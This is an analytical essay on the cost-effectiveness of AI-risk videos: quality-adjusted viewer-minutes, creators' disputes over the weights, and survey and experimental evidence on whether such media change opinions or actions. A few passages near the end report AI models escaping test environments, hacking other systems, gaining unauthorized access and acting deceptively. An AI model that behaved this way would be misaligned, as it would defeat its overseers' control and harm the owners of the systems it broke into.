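Abramovitch compared the channels with three ways of paying for attention directly. Paying people the global average income of about $6 an hour to watch buys 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about 3 cents per 15-second view, or 8 minutes per dollar. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million people, also about 8 minutes per dollar. He multiplied the Super Bowl figure by 3 because the audience was mostly American, which gives 24 QAVM per dollar. None of these prices includes the cost of making the video.

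Comparing 150 to 300 weighted minutes with 8 or 10 unweighted ones is unfair. But the best channels in the table delivered 250 to 360 unweighted minutes per dollar, so their advantage doesn't depend on the weights. The channels at the bottom have only about a twofold advantage.

Newspapers are stronger competition. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to get extinction risk covered in the traditional press, calculated 254 minutes of reading per dollar. He warned that his readership figures were based mostly on circulation and might be too high.

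The study measures the results of past spending, but donors need to know what additional money would achieve. They can buy another million advertising views at roughly the usual price, but they can't count on getting another film as successful as the AI 2027 one. The list also left out creators who gave up early.

### Trazzi's TikTok channel

Trazzi wrote that correct data raised the TikTok channel's score from 18 to 389 QAVM per dollar. Both numbers must be viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting. Abramovitch had given the channel a combined weight of 0.1, so a weighted score of 389 on Trazzi's budget of $8,000 would require 31 million minutes of viewing. That is about six minutes per view, but nearly all the clips were shorter than four minutes.

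The original study's estimate of minutes watched was clearly too low. The study had calculated it from the number of views and the average clip length, which worked out at about five seconds per view. Trazzi's own data showed more than half a minute per view.

The two also disagreed about cost. Trazzi counted only the four weeks that donors had funded, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch applied that rate to all 13 weeks since the first clip, because creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves. This seems right, since he had treated Drew Spartz's unpaid year on Species the same way, provided the minutes also cover all 13 weeks. Trazzi later gave the 13-week total as 4.15 million minutes.

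| Version of the TikTok data | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | QAVM at a weight of 0.1 | QAVM at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original study | 430,000 | $24,000 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | 3.1 million | $8,000 | 389 | 39 | 389 |
| Trazzi's minutes and Abramovitch's cost, 13 weeks | 4.15 million | $26,000 | 160 | 16 | 160 |

The last two columns use Abramovitch's weight and Trazzi's own, which was 3 for the audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for the message. Trazzi pointed out that 88% of the channel's viewers were over 25 and more than half lived in rich countries. Trazzi first gave the clips a fidelity of 0.9. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that people scrolling through TikTok hardly engage with what they see, and Trazzi halved the score after noticing that Cognitive Revolution had only 0.5.

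Nanda thought a weight of 0.1 might be reasonable for TikTok but that 0.2 was too low for Trazzi's long YouTube interviews. Trazzi made the good point that Cognitive Revolution, which had republished one of them, had a weight about 12 times as high. The same interview can reach a better audience on another channel, but probably not one 12 times better.

With the corrected minutes, short clips no longer rank last. They get 160 minutes per dollar, slightly more than The AI Risk Network. The study's finding that short clips are a poor use of money therefore depends almost entirely on the weight of 0.1.

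### The first minute and the hundredth

Jeff Kaufman questioned whether to count minutes at all. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, because a speaker covers the most important things first. The formula ranks the long video higher, with 240 million minutes against 200 million. Kaufman concluded that short videos scored poorly because of the choice of metric.

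Abramovitch wasn't sure about Kaufman's example but said he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. By that standard, one person who watches for an hour is worth 17 to 20 who watch for two minutes, while under the formula, that viewer is worth 30. He considered this close enough to treat value as proportional to viewing time.

Dickens suspected that value falls off much faster and suggested using the logarithm of the minutes. An hour-long viewer is then worth only about six of the short video's viewers, and it takes 17 million hour-long viewers to match that video. A plain logarithm gives negative values below one minute, so it would need adjusting for TikTok. Chen also pointed out that YouTube's data don't show how many videos from different channels the same person has watched, so nobody can tell a viewer's first minute on the subject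 from the hundredth.

In his main defence, Abramovitch asked when anyone had taken action because of a video lasting less than a minute. He thought people change careers because of books and long podcasts. Matt Brooks replied that almost nobody acts on any video, even a good 30-minute one. He thought short clips were valuable because TikTok then shows the viewer more on the subject. He would prefer 20 million 25-second views to 500,000 half-hour views of Cognitive Revolution. The podcast views would total nearly twice as many viewer-minutes, but he thought its audience was mostly already convinced or watching for entertainment.

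Chen thought both formats were useful. He expected short videos to be better at introducing people to a subject, and long ones to be better at persuading them to act or informing people who already work in the field. A single score can't account for this difference unless the donor has decided which of these purposes to pay for.

### Advertising prices as a measure of influence

Spartz thought CPM could measure the influence of any creator, not only makers of short clips. By that measure, podcasts rank above long YouTube videos because they can charge more per view. Trazzi used the same reasoning to argue for an audience weight of 6 on YouTube, where advertisers paid an average of $14.80 per thousand playbacks with ads. According to a website Trazzi found, that rate was near or above the cutoff for the top 2.5% in the United States and Britain.

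Spartz's own figures suggest that the value of extra minutes falls steeply, although he also said that it does not. His 40-minute video earned less than twice as much per view as his 10-minute one. If viewers watched the same share of each, the shorter video earned more than twice as much per minute watched. The price also partly reflects where YouTube puts advertisements.

Short clips aren't clearly a worse buy either, even if Spartz is right that a short view is worth 10 to 100 times less than a long one. In the study's data, an average view of Species lasted about ten minutes, roughly 12 times as long as a view of one of Trazzi's clips. By Spartz's estimate, a minute of short video is therefore worth from about an eighth as much as a minute of Species to slightly more than one.

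CPM is still useful as a check on audience weights, because creators can't choose it to suit themselves. But advertisers would pay more to reach a wealthy property developer than a poor computer science student, while AI safety groups would usually rather reach the student.

### Young channels

Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, preferred to judge a show by its chance of becoming a major influence on the discussion of AI. He wrote that Nvidia would also have scored badly in its first year, since a project that can grow spends money early for results that come later. Dickens, whose three calculations all ranked Doom Debates last, agreed that they probably undervalued the show.

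Abramovitch had heard similar arguments from many creators and refused to include forecasts, because every creator would have a reason to expect their own channel to grow. He advised funders to look at growth rates separately. This seems sensible, and being new can't by itself explain a low score, since Species was about a year old and AI in Context had released its first film only two months earlier.

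Chen suggested that Shapira's show might be valuable even if few people watched it, because an interview with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, could make the field more respectable and put Buterin's views on record.

### Counting actions instead of minutes

One commenter compared QAVMs to the number of bednets a charity hands out, as opposed to the cases of malaria it prevents. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, tried to get closer to the second kind of measure. Since Abramovitch had said that he wanted career changes, protests and letters to the government, Trazzi proposed counting them:

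**Quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view × Qn × Qo**

Qn is higher if a video does something few others do, and Qo if its ideas are original. Watch time disappears from the formula.

Trazzi's main example was Siliconversations, a small channel missing from the original ranking. In May 2025 it released the ControlAI collaboration "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which is entirely about emailing lawmakers. The video led to more than 2,000 emails when it had at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had about 18 times as many views but, from what people at both organizations told Trazzi, led to many fewer emails. It would have needed 35,000 emails to match the smaller channel's rate.

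This is good evidence that a video built around one request gets more people to act than one with a link underneath. The count of 2,000 emails may overstate how many people acted, since users of ControlAI's tools have sent about five messages each on average. At that rate, 400 people would have sent them, or one for every 200 views.

The formula is seriously flawed because it gives a video without a call to action a score of zero, however much the video teaches. Trazzi saw part of this problem and called the approach "a bit short-sighted", because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. The post therefore also recommends comparing podcasts with podcasts and clips with clips, and asking where the field is losing potential recruits. That would help a funder choose between two podcasts, but not between a podcast and an animation channel.

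The originality factor favours films like *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute drama about superintelligence. Trazzi thought one viewing would change a person's mind much more than the average of five videos about AI 2027. If the film's $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute covered its cost, and each of its 507,000 views covered a third of the film on average, it got about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, close to Cognitive Revolution's figure. Abramovitch added the film to his unweighted list later that month.

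### Which results hold up

AI in Context and Species do well however one counts. Creators supplied the data for both channels, and both stay in the top four for minutes per dollar even with all of Miles's and Trazzi's corrections. Chen had expected cheap, quick videos to be the best value, but changed his mind because of AI in Context, which spent the most per video. Dickens attributed the channel's strong result to the way the study weighted views, but it also came second on Dickens's own list of views per dollar.

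Doom Debates stays near the bottom unless one counts future growth. Rational Animations does poorly on both views and minutes, but its weighted score is less certain. Trazzi objected that its audience weight was 4 while Miles's was 12. With a weight of 12, a fidelity of 0.5 and full agreement on the message, Rational Animations would score about 180, within the range Abramovitch gave for good channels.

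The finding that the channels bought more minutes per dollar than advertising also holds. Even the lowest figure in the original data, 18 minutes per dollar for TikTok, was about twice what YouTube promotion would have bought, and the TikTok figure was far too low. The podcasts are a partial exception. Trazzi suspected that some had bought many of their views through advertising, in which case their minutes cost about as much as advertising does. Abramovitch replied that their costs already included any advertising spending.

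The claims about format and about Miles are much weaker. Short clips rank first by views, fifth by views and minutes combined, and last under Abramovitch's weights. Miles ranks seventh on the original minutes and could be first after his corrections.

Better weights would need evidence from viewers. An economics student at Berkeley asked donors on Manifund for $14,800 to collect some. The student planned to hold eight watch parties with ten people each, have three trained raters score about 50 videos for accuracy and depth of reflection, and pay four experts to check the scoring rules. The project could replace one person's judgement of fidelity with several people's, but 80 volunteers in Berkeley would probably resemble the people who had already named Miles.

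Abramovitch had planned to extend the method to podcasts, books, articles and open letters, and eventually to compare communications with research and lobbying. In April 2026 a commenter on Trazzi's original question asked whether Manifund had published anything. Chen pointed to the YouTube study and said nothing else was planned.

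## Whether the videos change minds or behaviour

In December 2025, when AI in Context's first two films had a combined 11.6 million views, Messinger wrote that the team still did not know how much impact it was having. It had plenty of data on views and watch time, but little on who the viewers were or whether they did anything differently afterwards. Messinger called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to settle on a final measure within a quarter or two.

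A film can get people's attention, improve their understanding, change their opinions or lead them to act, but achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Someone can watch all 35 minutes of the AI 2027 film and misunderstand it, disagree with it, or agree and do nothing. Most of the figures that channels publish measure attention. There is very little evidence about understanding. Palisade came close to measuring it in sessions with paid participants, but used them to improve an explanation, not to find out how many people understood it.

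### What an hour of viewing is worth

The team valued an hour of viewing at between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. YouTube viewers are less likely than readers to be the people the organization is looking for, and they probably concentrate less. But most of them would not have come across 80,000 Hours without the film.

At 11.4 cents per hour watched, the first film therefore cost between 34 cents and $34 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. For the MechaHitler film, at 41.5 cents, the range is about $1.25 to $125. Messinger thought that even at the lowest valuation, the cost compared well with that of other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, which is more plausible at $34 than at $125. The comparison also leaves open what an hour of reading achieves.

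Someone from Animal Charity Evaluators asked Messinger what the films were for. The commenter said view counts were a good measure if the aim was awareness. If the aim was public discussion, the films could ask viewers to write about their worries in the comments, and if it was political pressure, the films would have to prepare viewers for a request to apply it. The commenter hoped to learn something for animal advocates, who have made many documentaries. Some funders of animal advocacy want more documentaries, mostly because of intuition or personal experience, but the commenter knew of no clear evidence that they were a cost-effective way to help animals.

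### Asking people before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory has tried to measure changes in opinion directly. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the Observatory's first study, which recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Each group of 50 participants saw one article or video. The videos were one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, one showing Elon Musk's warnings, and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings.

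Participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, before and after reading an article or watching a video. The Observatory counted people as converted if they added AI to the list or moved it higher. The conversion rate averaged 40% and ranged from 26% to 64% across items. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did somewhat better than articles, even though participants generally trusted YouTube channels less than the mainstream media.

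The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items.

| Item | Conversion rate | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | Not given | About 4 points | 1.3 |
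| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggested that trust explained much of the difference. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox. But two articles in the same magazine raised the estimated chance of extinction by 11 and 4 points, so the outlet can't be the whole explanation. Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, co-wrote the article with the smaller effect. With only 50 people per item, each conversion rate could also be off by up to 14 points in either direction.

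Neither study had a control group to show how much answers would change without the video. People who answer an open question twice within a few minutes sometimes give different answers, and the conversion rate counts those who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down. Some conversions would appear even if the video had no effect. The average estimates don't have this flaw, but participants could easily guess what the survey was about, and Prolific paid them to watch something they might have skipped. A commenter on the first study also warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated.

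The Observatory's founder has since put the average "persistent" conversion rate at 22%, about half the immediate rate. In at least the first study, the Observatory did not measure how long the effect lasted, but relied on earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Multiplying a YouTube film's views by 22% would therefore give a very unreliable estimate of how many people it converted.

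*Effective AI Outreach* describes a smaller pilot with 100 participants, in which short explainers raised concern about AI risks and support for regulating AI.

### Five headlines and a control group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to see five headlines with short introductions about extinction, about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

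The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.3 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. The increases in concern in the Observatory's second study were at least twice as large. The questions were different, and an article or video can have a larger effect than five headlines, but the Observatory's study also had no control group, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

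Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which was one criticism of ControlAI's SciShow episode. They found no consistent evidence that it does. Participants remained more worried about present harms whichever headlines they saw.

No comparable experiment seems to have been done on any of the AI-risk films, and a film would not necessarily do better than text. In the preregistered experiment in *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an AI-generated video about international relations did not produce the strongest emotional response, contrary to the researchers' expectations. AI in Context's films are presumably much better made than that video, which is a reason to test them.

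### Jobs, children and extinction

The Seismic Foundation's research is the main evidence that extinction is the wrong subject for a mass audience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2025 test of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. The test was meant to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, and they did this 15 times. Jobs scored highest and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, an important audience for YouTube channels.

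In polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but Trippenbach and colleagues point out that years of warnings have not produced a mass movement. Their paper gives three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like AI 2027 feels unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to anything they have experienced.

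Trippenbach and colleagues ranked messages against one another, so their results can't show that a message about extinction would fail to move anyone, or that one about jobs would succeed. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs, but they rarely connected the danger with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A one-sentence message about extinction also leaves out almost everything a half-hour film can add. The researchers list films that they think mobilized the public, including *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war. They argue that it worked because people at the time remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

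Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which participants reacted to a script about AI risk. In July the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of this. Many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed catastrophe as fearmongering.

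The script had also changed in other ways. It now included an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it described AI as dehumanizing instead of saying that AI makes people dumber. Engagious gives no numbers for the improvement, so it is hard to know how much of it came from the incident. Still, the result supports AI in Context's decision to build its second film around Grok's behaviour and Lebedev's practice of starting with something that has happened.

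Participants supported six specific policies, such as government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. An organization that wants those policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, has a harder task, because the six policies didn't include a ban and worries about jobs or privacy don't obviously lead people to support one.

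### From opinion to action

Changing someone's opinion may do little to make them act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. Some of the conversations were meant to persuade people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group talked to the model about something unpolitical. The attempts at persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Signing was easy, but people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

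In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight ways of persuading people. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight. Getting people to form a concrete plan to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Participants who said they had learned a lot had usually changed their opinions more, but they were no more likely to have signed.

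The researchers found no correlation between an approach's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. However, they compared only 15 combinations of model and approach in one experiment and eight approaches in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The finding about facts is more convincing because facts had no advantage in getting signatures in either experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. This could explain why Siliconversations' video about emailing lawmakers produced far more emails per view than ControlAI's animated film. The small channel's regular viewers were probably already sympathetic, and the video asked them to do one easy thing. If the same pattern holds for video, a film that introduces people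 to AI risk probably won't produce many emails, even with good links below it.

Other evidence about whether viewers act is mostly anecdotal. Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* credits an interview with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy with bringing many people to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, but gives no number. The post suggests that 80,000 Hours could check whether its traffic rose after Robert Miles published a video on AI safety careers with a link to its advice service, and that ControlAI could report how many visitors each of its collaborations brought. These figures would be easy to collect. They would miss people who searched for the site a week later and include some who would have found it anyway, but they would still be much closer to what funders want than a view count.

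### Story, argument and repetition

Messinger and Floyd chose a story because they expected strangers to watch one. The view counts support that expectation, but it is less clear whether stories also persuade. *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness* cites several research reviews that found that stories move people's beliefs, intentions and behaviour towards the views in the story. But *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports experiments in which television drama about conspiracies failed to persuade its viewers.

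When stories do persuade, the effect may last. *Stories in Action* describes a study in which people read a fictional account of a kidnapping that contained false claims. The readers became less sure of their earlier, correct beliefs, and two weeks later they were more certain of their changed beliefs. Viewers of fictional takeover films could likewise become surer over time of what they took from a film, including its mistakes.

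A more basic problem is that research often compares a story with nothing. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* criticizes studies that use stories to correct misinformation for this reason, since many of the successful ones did not compare the story with a plain correction. AI in Context had to choose between a story and an argument, so it needed to know which would work better.

*The As-If Machine (2026)* offers a fairer comparison, though on other subjects. Participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding and satellite cybersecurity. The stories made both risks feel closer than a short description did, by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But support for the policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Making a distant danger feel closer evidently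 doesn't reliably change what people want done about it.

Some critics think that alarm without an argument leaves people distrustful or helpless. Reardon made a similar complaint about the first film, and Fortune (2026) wrote that warnings in general leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". The experiments support only part of this. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised concern even though they had hardly any room for an argument. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, facts helped to change opinions but were the least effective way of getting signatures. Reardon may well be right that a film with a proper argument would convince more people, but there is little reason to expect it to produce more emails.

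The closest thing to a test of the argument itself is a survey from a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports people's answers before and after Soares gave a 13-minute talk, discussed objections with Kestin and took questions. Participants estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most people's answers did not change. Those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

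This study also had no control group, and Soares, the speaker, co-wrote it. The audience was unusual too, with a median answer of about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Still, the larger change among newcomers is encouraging for anyone trying to reach new viewers on YouTube.

It is less encouraging for the view that repeated exposure matters more than any single film. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* bases that view on Trazzi's experience with AI 2027. Trazzi heard a podcast interview about it, read the scenario, watched two films and edited clips of Kokotajlo, and understood more each time. Few viewers are that interested. But Trazzi was describing understanding, while Kestin and Soares asked for a probability. The first encounter may change opinions most, and later ones may help people understand the reasons.

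Research on elections gives some support for repeating a message. According to *On or off topic?*, the political scientists Kalla and Broockman found that campaign messages have very small, sometimes undetectable, effects on results. Voters encounter so many messages before an election that seeing one once hardly matters. Films about AI risk may change minds more easily because many viewers have no firm opinion yet, but that advantage will shrink as the subject becomes more familiar and more partisan.

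### Polls and the Coxon thread

Awareness of the risk has grown. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who named AI, robots or computers among three possible causes of human extinction. That share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Each survey had about 300 participants, again from Prolific. The increase since December 2025 is probably too large to be due to sampling chance, though the Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

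The channels grew during the same period, but they can explain very little of the rise in awareness. If each of the first film's 8.9 million views by December 2025 came from a different American adult, and 22% of those viewers lastingly changed their minds, that would be about 2 million people, or 0.7% of American adults. A survey of 300 people can't detect such a small change. Most of the film's views also came before the December survey, while awareness rose fastest after it.

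The Observatory credits faster progress in AI, media attention and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Public polls that autumn would have reflected the effect of this news as well as that of any film.

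Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, posted on 8 September 2026 after the Observatory's latest survey, made the polls even harder to interpret. It had over 115 million views the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and over 150 million the day after. AI in Context's most successful film took 11 months to reach 10.8 million views. A view on X may be only a glance, but the thread also led to days of press coverage.

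Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's warning was not new. Coxon was a more unusual messenger. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the company's importance. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

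If a poll now shows more concern than in August, nobody can say how much of the increase came from Coxon, the escaped models or the films. Asking people where they first heard about the risk would help only a little, since Coxon may have led them to look for a YouTube film, or a film may have led them to believe Coxon.

### An experiment on the films themselves

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees a film, since the news will affect both groups alike. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose (2025)* used a simple version of this design. Some participants watched a real person argue for a policy such as a higher minimum wage, while others watched a video on an unrelated topic. Both groups then gave their opinions.

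Researchers could test AI in Context by showing one group the AI 2027 film, a second group a plain lecture of the same length that makes the same case, and a third group a documentary about something else. A fourth group could watch the same amount of material in short videos over five weeks, to test the effect of repetition. Afterwards, everyone would take a quiz on what the film explained, estimate the risk and rank AI among other political issues. They would also get a personal link to a tool for writing to lawmakers, so that the researchers could see who used it.

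The researchers would have to ask again later, because changes in attitude may not last. *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last* followed readers of *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a book about where food comes from, and found that only some of their new attitudes lasted a year. The researchers should also plan from the start to examine newcomers separately, because an average effect of zero can hide real effects in particular groups, as *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes.

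Testing whether a film changes opinions costs less than testing whether it changes behaviour, because it takes fewer participants. If half the comparison group holds an opinion, researchers need about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point rise. If 0.5% of people would write to a lawmaker without seeing the film and the film doubles that to 1%, researchers need about 4,700 per group for the same chance. Paying two groups of that size $12 an hour for 45 minutes would cost about $85,000, roughly half of what the first film cost to make.

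Paid participants would mostly watch to the end, however, while the average view on YouTube lasts about ten minutes. A second experiment could observe people's normal behaviour. ControlAI could advertise a film in half of Britain's 650 parliamentary constituencies, chosen at random, and compare the number of emails from each half. Its tool must already identify a person's constituency to find the right MP. Some people in the other half would see the film anyway, so the comparison would understate its effect, but ControlAI would learn whether the advertised film led to emails that people would not otherwise have sent.
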